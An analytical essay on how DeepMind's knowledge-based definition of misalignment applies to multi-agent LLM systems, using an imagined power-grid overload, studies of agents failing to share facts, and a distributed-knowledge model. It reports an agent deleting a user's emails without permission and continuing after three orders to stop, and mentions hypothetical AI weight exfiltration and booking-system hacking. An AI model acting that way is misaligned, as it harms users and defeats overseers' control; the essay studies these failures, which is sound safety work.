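# Whose knowledge counts when an AI system made of several parts causes harm

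## What does it mean for an AI system to cause harm knowingly?

In AI safety research, misalignment means roughly that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who built it. In April 2025, Google DeepMind published its plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines misalignment more exactly. Under its definition, harm that the developer did not intend is misalignment if the system knew it was causing that harm, and a mistake if it did not.

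This test, the *knowledge criterion*, assumes that there is one identifiable thing that either knew or did not know. That is a fairly safe assumption when a single model answers a single question. But many current systems consist of several models and search tools that pass text to one another, and one part can hold a fact that another part needed.

### The parts of a system

Most such systems are built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. The model works from its *context*, the text available to it when it produces an output, which can include instructions, documents and the results of earlier searches. Its only other source of information is what training stored in its *weights*, the numbers that determine how the network responds. An *instance* is one run of a model with its own context, so instances with the same weights can have access to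 different facts.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working product of this kind. A lead agent reads the user's question, chooses a strategy and creates other agents, which search in parallel and send back condensed results. The lead agent is a *planner*, also called an orchestrator, which divides the task and assigns the parts to other agents. Each of those agents is a *subagent*, which carries out its part and usually has access only to what the planner sent it and what it finds itself. Many systems also have a *retrieval step*, which searches stored documents and passes selected text to a model. The simplest version selects the passages most similar to the query. Planners, subagents and retrieval steps are all *components*, parts that receive their own input and produce their own output.

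Developers separate the contexts deliberately. Subagents condense a large body of material into what the planner needs, so the planner necessarily receives less information than they do. On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a planner with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, though it used much more computation. Developers therefore have good reason to build systems in which no component has all the information.

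A *persona* is the character that a developer trains or prompts a model to play, such as a courteous assistant with a name and a job. It has no input or output of its own, because the underlying network produces all of its words. But what the character claims to know can differ from what the network represents.

### Knowledge in the widest sense

Shah and colleagues sort risks into four areas by the countermeasures they call for, which largely means sorting them by who, if anyone, had bad intent. In *misuse*, a user deliberately directs the system to do harm, as when a hacker wants help attacking critical infrastructure. *Structural risks* come from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems, usually over a long time, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. The other two areas differ in whether the AI system knows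 it is causing harm. *Misalignment* is harm that the system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. A *mistake* is a short sequence of outputs that does harm without the system knowing it would and without the user having asked for it. They give the example of an AI system that took sarcasm for serious advice and suggested glue to keep the cheese on a pizza.

The definition then depends largely on the word "know", for which Shah and colleagues adopt an "expansive notion of knowledge". Under the precise definition, behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in the process that trained it. An *extrinsic reason* lies in the outside world. For example, a system might make a normally funny joke about death to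 a user who is at a funeral. If nobody told the system about the funeral, the joke is a mistake, because the harm depends on a circumstance to which the system had no access.

The system need not be able to state the factor. A language model may fail to put it into words even when researchers can detect it with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the network's internal activations. Shah and colleagues count such a factor as intrinsic, and in that sense the system "knows" about it. They compare this with a person's unconscious biases, which the person may be unable to describe.

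This account covers much more than "knowingly" does in ordinary speech. A lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned on this account, even if nothing in it resembles a decision to discriminate. Training that rewards profit and punishes insider trading only when someone catches it could lead a trading system to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraud. That system would also be misaligned, even though its belief is sincere.

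The definition is ambiguous, however, and this becomes a serious problem once a system has parts. It requires that a factor be available to the system and that it be a reason for the harmful output. In the lending case, the applicant's group clearly meets both conditions because it shifts the score. In the funeral case, "reason" has a looser meaning, because the funeral explains why the joke did harm but not why the system told it. A network or a neighbouring component may also contain a fact that explains the harm but played no part in producing the output. That fact is available to the system, but whether it is an intrinsic reason depends on which meaning of "reason" one uses, and the definition fits either.

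Shah and colleagues also state that the four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights, which is both misalignment and misuse. Filan (2025), in *45*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, discussed the scheme with Samuel Albanie, one of the paper's authors, and raised a case in which one AI asks another for information that helps it do harm, so the first is misaligned and the second is misused. Albanie answered that dangerous requests between AIs were outside the paper's scope, and that the approach does not explicitly handle harm that builds up piecemeal across many actors. He was thinking of separate actors, possibly at different developers, but the components of one product can produce the same pattern.

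Overlap of this kind is not a problem for misuse and misalignment, since a developer can apply both sets of countermeasures. Misalignment and mistake are harder to combine, because a single knower cannot both know and not know that the same output causes harm.

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the paper, calls the area of mistakes "accidents" and defines misalignment by goals rather than knowledge. A system is misaligned when it pursues a goal different from what humans intended. In the announcement's example, a system asked to book cinema tickets hacks the booking system to get seats that other people already have. A component that held a crucial fact and passed nothing on, with no aim of its own, would not be misaligned by this definition, but it might be by the longer paper's. The announcement is a summary for the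 general public, and the paper's definition is more carefully worked out, but the difference shows that including "knowingly" in the definition can change what counts as misaligned.

### What hangs on the verdict

Shah and colleagues propose to address misalignment first through oversight. If overseers knew everything the system knew when it produced an output, and always judged that output correctly, they could rule misalignment out. A very capable system will have reasons that people cannot follow unaided, so Shah and colleagues propose using AI to expose those reasons, for example by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. As a second line of defence, the developer treats the model like an employee who cannot be fully trusted, monitoring what it does and limiting what it can access.

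Shah and colleagues treat mistakes differently. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so the main remedy is a more capable system. Where the stakes are higher, they suggest keeping AI out of the most extreme situations or adding a *shield*, a separate check that verifies each action before it takes effect, as engineers did with an AI system that cooled data centres. They also recommend deploying systems in stages, as with self-driving cars. They think mistakes are unlikely to cause severe harm except in the invention of dangerous technologies and in military use, and the rest of their paper does not cover mistakes.

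Misjudging whether a system caused harm knowingly therefore has practical consequences. A developer who treats the harm as a mistake might give its agents better data, which may change nothing if one component already had the data and let the harm go ahead. Overseers who make the opposite error will look for a flaw inside a model when the problem was a message that never arrived.

### Two readings of "AI system"

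"AI system" most naturally means the whole assembly that a developer deploys and a customer uses. On that reading, a fact that any component holds is present in the system, which is what the definition of an intrinsic reason requires. The system would therefore count as having known about a warning that one subagent read but left out of its summary.

Yet Shah and colleagues classify a case very like this as a mistake. They discuss methods that break a problem into subproblems, such as Tree of Thoughts, in which a language model explores branching lines of reasoning. When the AI system works on a deeply nested subproblem, they write, it may not know the goals and constraints of the overall task. When it combines partial solutions at a higher level, it may lack context about how they were produced and use them wrongly. They compare this to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, before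 which upper management did not take concerns from lower levels seriously enough. In both cases, the missing context exists at another level of the same AI system. If we treat the whole system as the knower, it had that context, and the harm looks like misalignment rather than a mistake.

The passage makes better sense if "the AI system" means whichever part is at work. Other wording supports that narrower reading. Shah and colleagues call alignment a property of the model and say that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment for given inputs, whereas assessing mistakes requires looking at the broader deployment. A fact in some other component would then belong to the surroundings, like the funeral. This conflict is an inference from the wording. Shah and colleagues do not raise it when discussing the risk areas, and they may have had a single model in mind for most of their examples.

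The narrower reading also has a problem, because "the model" may mean the weights or one instance with its context. A planner and a subagent that run on the same weights are one model in the first sense and two in the second. The Challenger comparison fits only loosely, because a manager who hears a concern and discounts it is in a different position from a component that never received one.

### The grid example

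Shah and colleagues illustrate mistakes with an imagined AI agent that runs a power grid and, unaware that a transmission line requires maintenance, burns the line out by overloading it. The same accident can happen in a system with a planner, a subagent and a retrieval step. Suppose the line can normally carry 100 megawatts (MW), maintenance has cut its limit to 60, and the subagent sends 80. The line burns out and the power fails. Assume that every language model in the system has the general knowledge that a load above the limit can destroy a line and that the developer does not want this. The five versions below differ in where the particular facts are. The subagent has information about the lower limit only in version E.

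| Version | Where the facts are | Verdict if the whole assembly is the knower | Verdict if each component is its own knower |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The planner knows the limit and the load, and gives the order | Misalignment | Misalignment in the planner, a mistake by the subagent |
| B | The retrieval step holds both and reports nothing | Misalignment | A mistake by the subagent; the retrieval step is disputable |
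| C | The retrieval step holds the limit, the planner the load, and nothing combines them | Disputable | Mistake |
| D | No component holds the limit | Mistake | Mistake |
| E | The subagent's persona professes not to know the limit, which its network represents | Misalignment, by the probe clause | Misalignment, by the probe clause |

Version A is the easiest case because one component had everything it needed to foresee the damage and gave the order that caused it. The subagent resembles the second machine in Filan's pair, which another AI uses.

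In B, the component with the facts produced no output, and the definition is about outputs that cause harm. The type of retrieval step also matters. A plain search index that stores a maintenance notice and a load schedule cannot predict anything from them, but a language model that read both and returned a summary without a warning could have predicted the harm. The model might have omitted the warning because it was instructed to be brief or for some worse reason, and the knowledge criterion does not distinguish the two because it depends only on what the system knew.

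C is harder because both numbers are in the system, but no component contains the conclusion that 80 exceeds 60. Whether C meets the definition depends entirely on the words "in principle". The system as built never foresees the overload, though one that compared the two records would foresee it immediately. C does not fit well as a structural risk either. Although the harm comes from how the parts interact, the overload takes minutes, and a single shield that compared every load with the current limit would have stopped it.

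D is the paper's own case with the components made explicit, and both readings agree on it. This holds only while the limit on what the system can know lies outside the system. Shah and colleagues mention medical staff who pass on vital information by word of mouth, which an AI with access only to digital records cannot find. A maintenance log is different because a developer can connect it to the retrieval step. If the developer did so and no search ever opened the log, whether the case is still D depends on whether an unread file counts as part of the system or part of its environment.

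In E the difficulty arises within one component. A prompt might have the subagent play a control-room assistant who sees only the day's schedule and who, when asked, says it has no information about a lower limit. A probe still recovers 60 from the activations. Under the probe clause, the system counts as having known the limit despite the denial. But the probe alone cannot establish that the number influenced the decision to send 80, which an investigator would also have to show under the stricter meaning of "reason".

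## How does the component that acts come to lack what another component knows?

In four of the five versions of the grid example, the subagent that burns out the line has no information about the lower limit. This can happen without any component hiding the limit, because ordinary systems can lose a fact whenever text passes from one component to another. A single component can also lose facts when its context fills up.

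### One task through four components

In Version C, one component had the line's limit and another had the load. Suppose the system also has a second subagent, and an operator asks the system to send 80 MW to a district for the evening peak while keeping every line within the limit that currently applies. The planner assigns one subagent to check the line (the *survey subagent*) and another to set the load (the *dispatch subagent*), and the two work in parallel. The document store contains a data sheet, which gives the line's normal limit of 100 MW, and a maintenance notice, which lowers it to 60 MW until Friday. The table lists the information each component has at each step.

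| Step | Planner | Retrieval step | Survey subagent | Dispatch subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The operator makes the request | "Send 80 MW; keep every line within its current limit" | No query yet | Idle | Idle |
| 2. The planner assigns the work | The request and both task descriptions | No query yet | "Report on the condition of the line" | "Send 80 MW to the district this evening" |
| 3. Both subagents search | No change | Two queries, with both documents in store | Its task and the maintenance notice (60 MW) | Its task and the data sheet (100 MW) |
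| 4. The survey subagent reports | As before, plus "line in service, some maintenance" | No change | Its task, the notice and its own report | No change |
| 5. The dispatch subagent acts | As before, plus "80 MW sent" | No change | Idle | Its task, the data sheet and its own order |

When the dispatch subagent acts, it compares 80 with 100 and finds enough margin. The survey subagent has the number that would have stopped the dispatch subagent, but not the load. The planner has the load and a report that sounds reassuring.

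The number 60 could have reached the dispatch subagent in several ways. The planner could have told the subagent to look for temporary limits, or the subagent's own search could have returned the notice. The survey subagent could have messaged the dispatch subagent, or given the planner a fuller report in time for the planner to step in.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-agent systems, gives a simple model of a single agent that describes the mechanism more exactly. At each step the agent receives an observation *x* and has a memory *m*. It selects a working context from them, *c* = φ(*x*, *m*), and reasons from *x* and *c* alone. After acting, it updates its memory to *m*′ = ψ(*m*, *h*), where *h* records what it observed, what it did and the feedback it received. Apart from what training stored in the weights, a fact outside *x*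 and *c* cannot affect the action. The fact may be missing because no other component sent it, because the update ψ dropped it from memory, or because the selection φ left it out of the working context. In the last case the agent has the fact in memory but cannot use it to choose that action, much like a company with a file that nobody has read.

### Thin instructions and parallel work

Anthropic found that the lead agent in its research system at first wrote instructions that were too short. When it asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for its task.

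*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes the same weakness, drawing on the experience of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In its hypothetical example, a user asks for a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent misunderstands its task and draws a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another makes a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a final agent has to combine the two.

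Giving every subagent a copy of the original request only partly solves the problem. In a real product, the request usually comes out of a longer conversation, and the planner may have consulted several tools before dividing the work. Details from either can change what a subtask means. Yan therefore recommends sharing the full record of an agent's work, not just individual messages. In the grid system, a copy of the request would have included the instruction to respect the "current limit", but the dispatch subagent would still have taken that limit to be 100.

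Subagents that run in parallel also cannot see each other's choices. Even with the same background information, Yan's two subagents might draw the bird and the scenery in clashing styles, because every action involves choices that the instructions left open. In the system Anthropic described, the lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish before it continued. It could not steer them while they worked, and they could not coordinate with one another. If the grid system worked this way, even a perfect report from the survey subagent would reach the planner only after the dispatch subagent had sent the power.

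The two companies' accounts, published a day apart, agree on a good deal, although their titles suggest opposite advice. Anthropic considered multi-agent systems a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and it considered most coding tasks less suitable than research. Both companies were describing their own products, and neither reported how often a subagent lacked something important.

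Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that by the following spring, models had become better at condensing their context for others. Cognition now lets a manager agent divide a large task among child agents. But the managers tended to assume that the children had information which only the managers had, and the children did not by default write messages for their manager to pass on to the other children. Yan attributes this to the models not having been trained in settings that required such messages. Cognition has worked on both problems but does not claim to have solved them.

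Version A, where the planner knew the limit and the load and gave the order, is more complicated if the planner wrongly assumed that the subagent also knew the limit and would reduce the load. The planner would then have had every relevant fact about the line but been wrong about what the subagent knew. It could still have predicted the harm in principle, so the definition of an intrinsic reason probably covers the case, though "knowingly" seems a poor description of it.

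### What a search fails to return

The dispatch subagent might have found the maintenance notice by searching for itself, but it could also have missed it. A simple retrieval step returns only a fixed number of passages, those most similar to the query. A query about the line's capacity resembles a data sheet headed "Capacity" much more closely than a notice headed "Works until Friday". If the notice ranks just below the cut-off, the subagent gets no sign that it exists.

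Anthropic replaced this kind of one-off retrieval with a multi-step search, in which agents refine their queries as they learn more. This helps only if the agents write good queries and choose good sources. Anthropic's agents often began with long, specific queries that returned few results. Human testers also noticed that early versions tended to choose content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to attract search traffic, over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts reduced the problem. But an agent that searches the web for something that exists only in a company's internal messages won't find it, however the results are ranked.

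These failures are hard to tell apart from outside the system. When users complained that Anthropic's agents were missing obvious information, the company's engineers could not tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor source or a broken tool until they recorded every step of each run. In the grid example, such a log would distinguish version C, in which a component had the limit, from version D, in which none did.

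### Instructions that fall out of the context

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. In Anthropic's research system, the limit was 200,000 *tokens* (words or word fragments), and the system cut off any text beyond that, so the lead agent saved its plan to a separate memory at the start. Yan (2025) describes another solution, in which an additional model compresses the history of a task into its key details, events and decisions. He calls this "hard to get right", and Cognition trained a smaller model to do it.

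The compression is hard because it has to anticipate what will matter later. An instruction to wait for approval is especially easy to lose, because it may be one short sentence at the start of a long task, and nothing happens as long as the agent obeys it. Long contexts are another danger. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, list losing track of the task over long contexts among the common weaknesses of language models.

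Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported an apparent case in February 2026. She had given OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, access to her email and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered *compaction*, in which the agent replaces its long history with a summary. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, she wrote, "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction."

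The agent then began clearing the inbox. Yue described watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox" (Fortune, 2026). A screenshot on Willison's weblog shows that she told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., while it continued issuing commands, one of which included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was operating on.

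Nearly all of this rests on Yue's own posts. TechBriefly reports that more than 200 emails were deleted, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails, and attributes the explanation of the cause to her. CoClaw, a community archive about OpenClaw, notes that the public record does not independently confirm that compaction caused the loss. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. A leftover instruction could have prompted the agent to act once the instruction to wait was gone.

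Compaction would explain why the agent started deleting messages without permission, but not why it continued after Yue ordered it to stop. Those orders came later, so the summary that lost her first instruction could not have removed them too. Either they did not reach the model before it issued its next commands, or they reached it and had no effect.

If Yue is right about the cause, the agent received the crucial instruction, but its context no longer contained it at the moment of deletion, which points to a mistake. Over the whole session, however, the same component both received the instruction and broke it. A rule about which component knew something therefore also has to specify when it knew.

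### Findings that lose their caveats

The survey subagent accurately reported that the line was in service and that some maintenance was under way. But it left out the only detail that mattered, because it had to condense its findings and had no way to know that someone planned to send 80 MW.

Uncertainty can disappear in the same way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines teams of agents that each had to settle on a probability for a market question. In one team, the agents worked in sequence, each building on the previous agent's output. The early agents found little real evidence, but the later ones did not check this and gave a confident figure. In another team, whose members criticised each other's answers, pressure to agree suppressed a minority view that was correct. These two cases do not show how often this happens, but in both,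 the final answer did not reflect what an earlier component had found.

Reid and colleagues note that language models frequently misstate their confidence, so a subagent may leave a caveat out of its report. Models also tend to fill gaps with guesses. Yan describes a coding agent that can get advice from a stronger model. If the question depends on a file the coding agent never opened, the stronger model will often invent a theory instead of advising the agent to read the file. Qi and colleagues point out that a local error, such as an invented fact or a misdirected message, can spread through later rounds until its origin is hard to find. Keeping claims attached to their sources offers partial protection. In Anthropic's system, a separate agent finishes by matching each statement in the final report to a specific place in the documents, but this cannot restore a warning that was never in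 the report.

### Counting the failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to classify such failures. They studied 150 *traces*, records of what the agents wrote and did during a run, and derived a taxonomy called MAST. It has 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, "inter-agent misalignment" and inadequate checking of results. "Misalignment" here means only that the agents fail to work together, not that one of them knowingly does harm. The full dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. To label traces at this scale, they used a language model, which reached 94% accuracy against expert labels and a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

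Two of the labels are relevant to the knowledge criterion. "Information withholding" applies when one agent does not pass on useful information to the agent that acts. "Ignored other agent's input" applies when the acting agent receives the information but does not use it. In that case the information was in the acting agent's own context, so even the narrower reading of "AI system" would treat it as available to that agent. Two failures with the same result can therefore be classified differently, one as a mistake and the other as misalignment.

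*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) trained small language models to collaborate by rewarding them for useful exchanges of information. The study then applied the MAST procedure, with a newer judge model, to conversations among three models on three sets of tasks. The judge found information withholding in 18.5% of conversations before the training and 18.7% after it. The agents did get better at using information, as they ignored their teammates' input less often and were less likely to proceed without asking for clarification.

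The 18.5% figure comes from tests of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B-it, which are all far smaller than the leading systems. At least one set of tasks also deliberately divided the facts among the agents, so the figure is not an estimate for commercial products. The judge applies the withholding label to a conversation as a whole. The study separately counts whether agents shared particular private facts, and according to the study, the two measures capture different things. For example, an agent could reveal every fact on the list and still give an evasive answer that the judge marks as withholding.

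Counts of this kind also depend on how much the agents communicate. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies agents that can consult a stronger model, and it applies MAST to their failed runs. On SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, agents often ignored the advice when something other than the agent decided when to consult. They ignored it much less often on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. But an agent can ignore a message only if it receives one, and several other MAST labels also require some communication. The survey and dispatch subagents in the grid example never exchange a message. The lack of communication that caused the accident could therefore also lower the count of their communication failures.

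Agents that work for different people or companies raise further problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST came from systems whose agents share a planner and a workspace. Some of its labels do not apply when each agent has its own private context, and "information withholding" takes on a different meaning, since an agent that keeps its client's data out of a conversation may be doing what the client wants. Within a single organisation, the developer can change what every agent receives, but Reid and colleagues stress that this control disappears once the agents belong to several organisations.

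### Hidden profiles

Experiments can measure the loss more directly by controlling which facts each agent has. In 1985, Stasser and Titus developed a suitable design, which psychologists call the *hidden profile*, for human groups. Every member of a group receives the same shared facts, which point to a wrong answer, and also private facts that nobody else has. The group can find the right answer only by combining the private facts, but nobody tells the members that their information differs.

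People in groups are often bad at sharing what only one of them knows. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone already had than on facts only one member had. Groups with divided information were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the information.

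Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned this design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models. In one task, four agents must choose a refuge from North Hill, East Town and West City. The facts they share make the towns look attractive. West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide blocks its walking trails. Each agent is also told one further fact. The first is told that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts count against both towns and leave North Hill, which still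 has a driveway. As with the limit and the load in version C, the danger from the river and the dam becomes clear only when someone combines the two facts.

Li and colleagues first tested people and GPT-4.1 on three tasks, then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on the full set of tasks. They compared groups, both before and after discussion, to individuals who had all the facts from the start.

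| Participants | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | Individuals with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5% correct | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, 3 tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8.2% to 21.7%, depending on the model | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |

On the three shared tasks, discussion closed just over half the gap for people and less than a third for GPT-4.1. Individual people with all the facts did worse than GPT-4.1, so the human groups' advantage came from exchanging information, not from better reasoning.

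Stronger models did not reliably make better groups in this study. The best, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion, 31 percentage points below its own score with all the facts. A version of GPT-5 that used minimal reasoning fell 75 points short of its own full-information score. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but higher scores on tests of individual ability would be weak evidence of that.

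More discussion did not reliably help either. GPT-4.1 groups improved from 10.8% after 5 rounds to 23.3% after 15, but fell to 13.3% after 20, perhaps because the extra rounds reinforced an agreement that was already wrong. Larger groups generally gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points for groups of three and less than one point for groups of seven. But the decline was uneven: groups of six gained more than groups of five, and most group sizes had only five tasks.

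The 30.1% success rate comes from tasks in which dividing the information does great damage, so it should not be read as the rate for ordinary agent teams. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks, and Li and colleagues kept the 57 that individual agents could usually solve with all the facts but rarely with only their share. They added three tasks of their own and five from earlier studies of people. The shared facts in the benchmark always point to the wrong answer, whereas in real work they may well point to the right one, or the private facts may not matter.

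The tasks also measure wrong answers, not damage. The agents don't control a power line or an inbox, and picking East Town harms no one. They are also equals who all talk to one another, whereas a subagent often reports only to its planner. So the experiments do not measure how often systems like the one in the grid example cause harm. They do show that agents often leave out a decisive fact even when they have nothing to gain by withholding it. So if an investigator finds that the survey subagent read the maintenance notice and did not pass on the limit, that omission alone is weak evidence that the subagent was pursuing its own aim.

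### Which remedies helped

Li and colleagues compared several changes on the same 18 tasks to find out where the groups went wrong. In one condition, every agent had to disclose all its information in the first round. In another, an extra agent acted as a secretary and summarised what the others had disclosed. A third used a short, structured discussion in which each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

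| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% correct | 17.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured discussion | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Full disclosure in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models could nearly always combine the facts once they had been shared. The main problem was getting the agents to share them, and a secretary could not summarise facts that no agent had mentioned. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, telling the agents to share everything raised accuracy only to 46.7%. Asking one agent in four to act as a dissenter roughly doubled GPT-4.1's score, to 49.2%, but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%, so a developer would have to test this kind of remedy on the particular model.

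These results bear on Shah and colleagues' proposal to address mistakes mainly by building a more capable system. That makes sense if a component cannot tell that 80 exceeds 60, but it is less promising if each component could make the comparison but never receives both numbers. In these experiments, changing the rules of discussion helped far more than using a stronger model could be relied on to help.

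Full disclosure is much easier for a laboratory agent, though, which might have eight short facts, than for a research subagent, which may have read hundreds of pages. Sending everything to every agent would overfill their contexts again, and Anthropic found that its early agents distracted one another with too many updates. Yan still lists how to pass on context "without drowning the receiver" among the open questions.

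Cognition now limits which agents can act. Several agents may search, advise or review, but only one writes the code, so parallel agents do not make conflicting changes. When that agent consults a stronger model, it sends a copy of its entire context, because a selection might leave out what the adviser needs. The grid system could similarly let only the planner set loads, after the survey subagent had reported. This would prevent the two subagents from taking conflicting actions, but if the report omitted the limit, the same accident would still happen.

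Sharing less context sometimes works better, however. Cognition's review agent, which checks Devin's code, works best when it starts without any of the coding agent's context. It finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe, though these are the company's own figures, without a published comparison. Yan suggests that the reviewer benefits from a shorter context and from not having absorbed the user's mistaken instructions. The same principle would suit a shield for the power grid, which could compare the load with the limit without seeing the planner's reasons for sending the power.

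## Can a group know something that none of its members knows?

In version C of the grid example, the retrieval step has the line's limit of 60 MW, the planner has the load of 80 MW, and nothing compares the two. Whether the system as a whole knows of the overload depends on what it means for a group to know something. Computer scientists made that question precise so they could reason about networks of processors that each have only part of the information. Philosophers ask it about juries, companies and the scientific community, and disagree about the answer.

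### Five notions of knowledge

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines what a processor knows in terms of its *view*, which might be everything it has ever received or only what it holds in memory now. Several situations may fit the same view, and the processor knows a statement if the statement is true in all of them. The actual situation is always among them, so no processor can know something false.

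The table gives the standard notions for a statement *q* and a fixed group.

| Notion | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Member *i* knows *q* | Kᵢ*q* | *q* is true in every situation that fits *i*'s view |
| Someone knows *q* | S*q* | Kᵢ*q* holds for at least one member |
| Everyone knows *q* | E*q* | Kᵢ*q* holds for every member |
| Distributed knowledge of *q* | D*q* | *q* is true in every situation that fits all the members' views at once |
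| Common knowledge of *q* | C*q* | Everyone knows *q*, everyone knows that everyone knows *q*, and so on without end |

Common knowledge is the strongest form of group knowledge. If *q* is common knowledge (C*q*), then everyone in the group knows it (E*q*). If everyone knows it, then someone does (S*q*), and if someone knows it, then the group has distributed knowledge of it (D*q*). The reverse implications do not hold in general. The four are equivalent if all the processors share one memory and their knowledge depends only on its contents. A developer who gives every agent the full record is aiming for roughly this.

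Halpern and Moses illustrate common knowledge with two generals, A and B, who will win only if they attack together, and whose messenger may get lost or captured. If A sends a plan, A cannot rely on it until B confirms, B cannot rely on the confirmation until A acknowledges it, and so on. Each delivered message adds at most one level of "everyone knows", so no number of messages produces common knowledge, and Halpern and Moses prove that under these conditions neither general ever attacks. Preventing an overload does not require common knowledge, because it is enough that one component with control over the load knows about the danger.

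### Version C in four possible worlds

Suppose the limit is either 60 or 100 MW and the load is either 50 or 80 MW. Of the four possible worlds, the line overloads only in the actual one, where the limit is 60 MW and the load is 80 MW.

| Limit and load | Overload? | Fits the retrieval step's view | Fits the planner's view | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 50 | No | Yes | No | No |
| **60 and 80 (actual)** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |
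| 100 and 50 | No | No | No | No |
| 100 and 80 | No | No | Yes | No |

The retrieval step has the limit but cannot rule out a load of 50, and the planner has the load but cannot rule out a limit of 100. Each therefore has a safe world among its possibilities, and neither knows of the overload. To find out what they know between them, one keeps only the worlds that appear in both sets:

{(60, 50), (60, 80)} ∩ {(60, 80), (100, 80)} = {(60, 80)}

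The line overloads in the only world that remains possible once the two components' information is combined. The components therefore have distributed knowledge of the overload, even though neither knows of it alone, so S*q*, E*q* and C*q* are all false.

In the dangerous world, no component knows whether the line is safe, but in each of the other three, at least one does. If the load were 50, the planner would know that the line was safe without knowing the limit, because 50 is below both possible limits. If the limit were 100, the retrieval step would know it without knowing the load.

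The same calculation separates version C from version D. In version D, no component has the limit, so the world with a limit of 100 and a load of 80 remains in the intersection, and the system lacks even distributed knowledge. In version B, the retrieval step has both numbers, so someone knows. This holds even if the retrieval step is a plain search index that cannot compare two numbers, because Halpern and Moses's definition counts a processor as knowing everything that follows from its view, whether or not it ever works it out. They do not present this as the only correct definition. They write that where knowledge should match what a processor can actually do, the definition often has to take its computing power into account.

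Whether a system knew something also depends on which view of its knowledge we take. If Summer Yue was right about the compaction, her email agent still knew of her instruction on a view that counts everything it ever received, but not on one that counts only its current state.

### What sharing would change

A processor can act only on its own information, as Halpern and Moses stress, so the components' distributed knowledge of the overload could not affect the planner's order. They call the step from distributed knowledge to individual knowledge *fact discovery*. One of their examples is an algorithm that detects a deadlock, in which parts of a system are stuck waiting for one another. A shield that compared the load with the limit would detect the overload in the same way.

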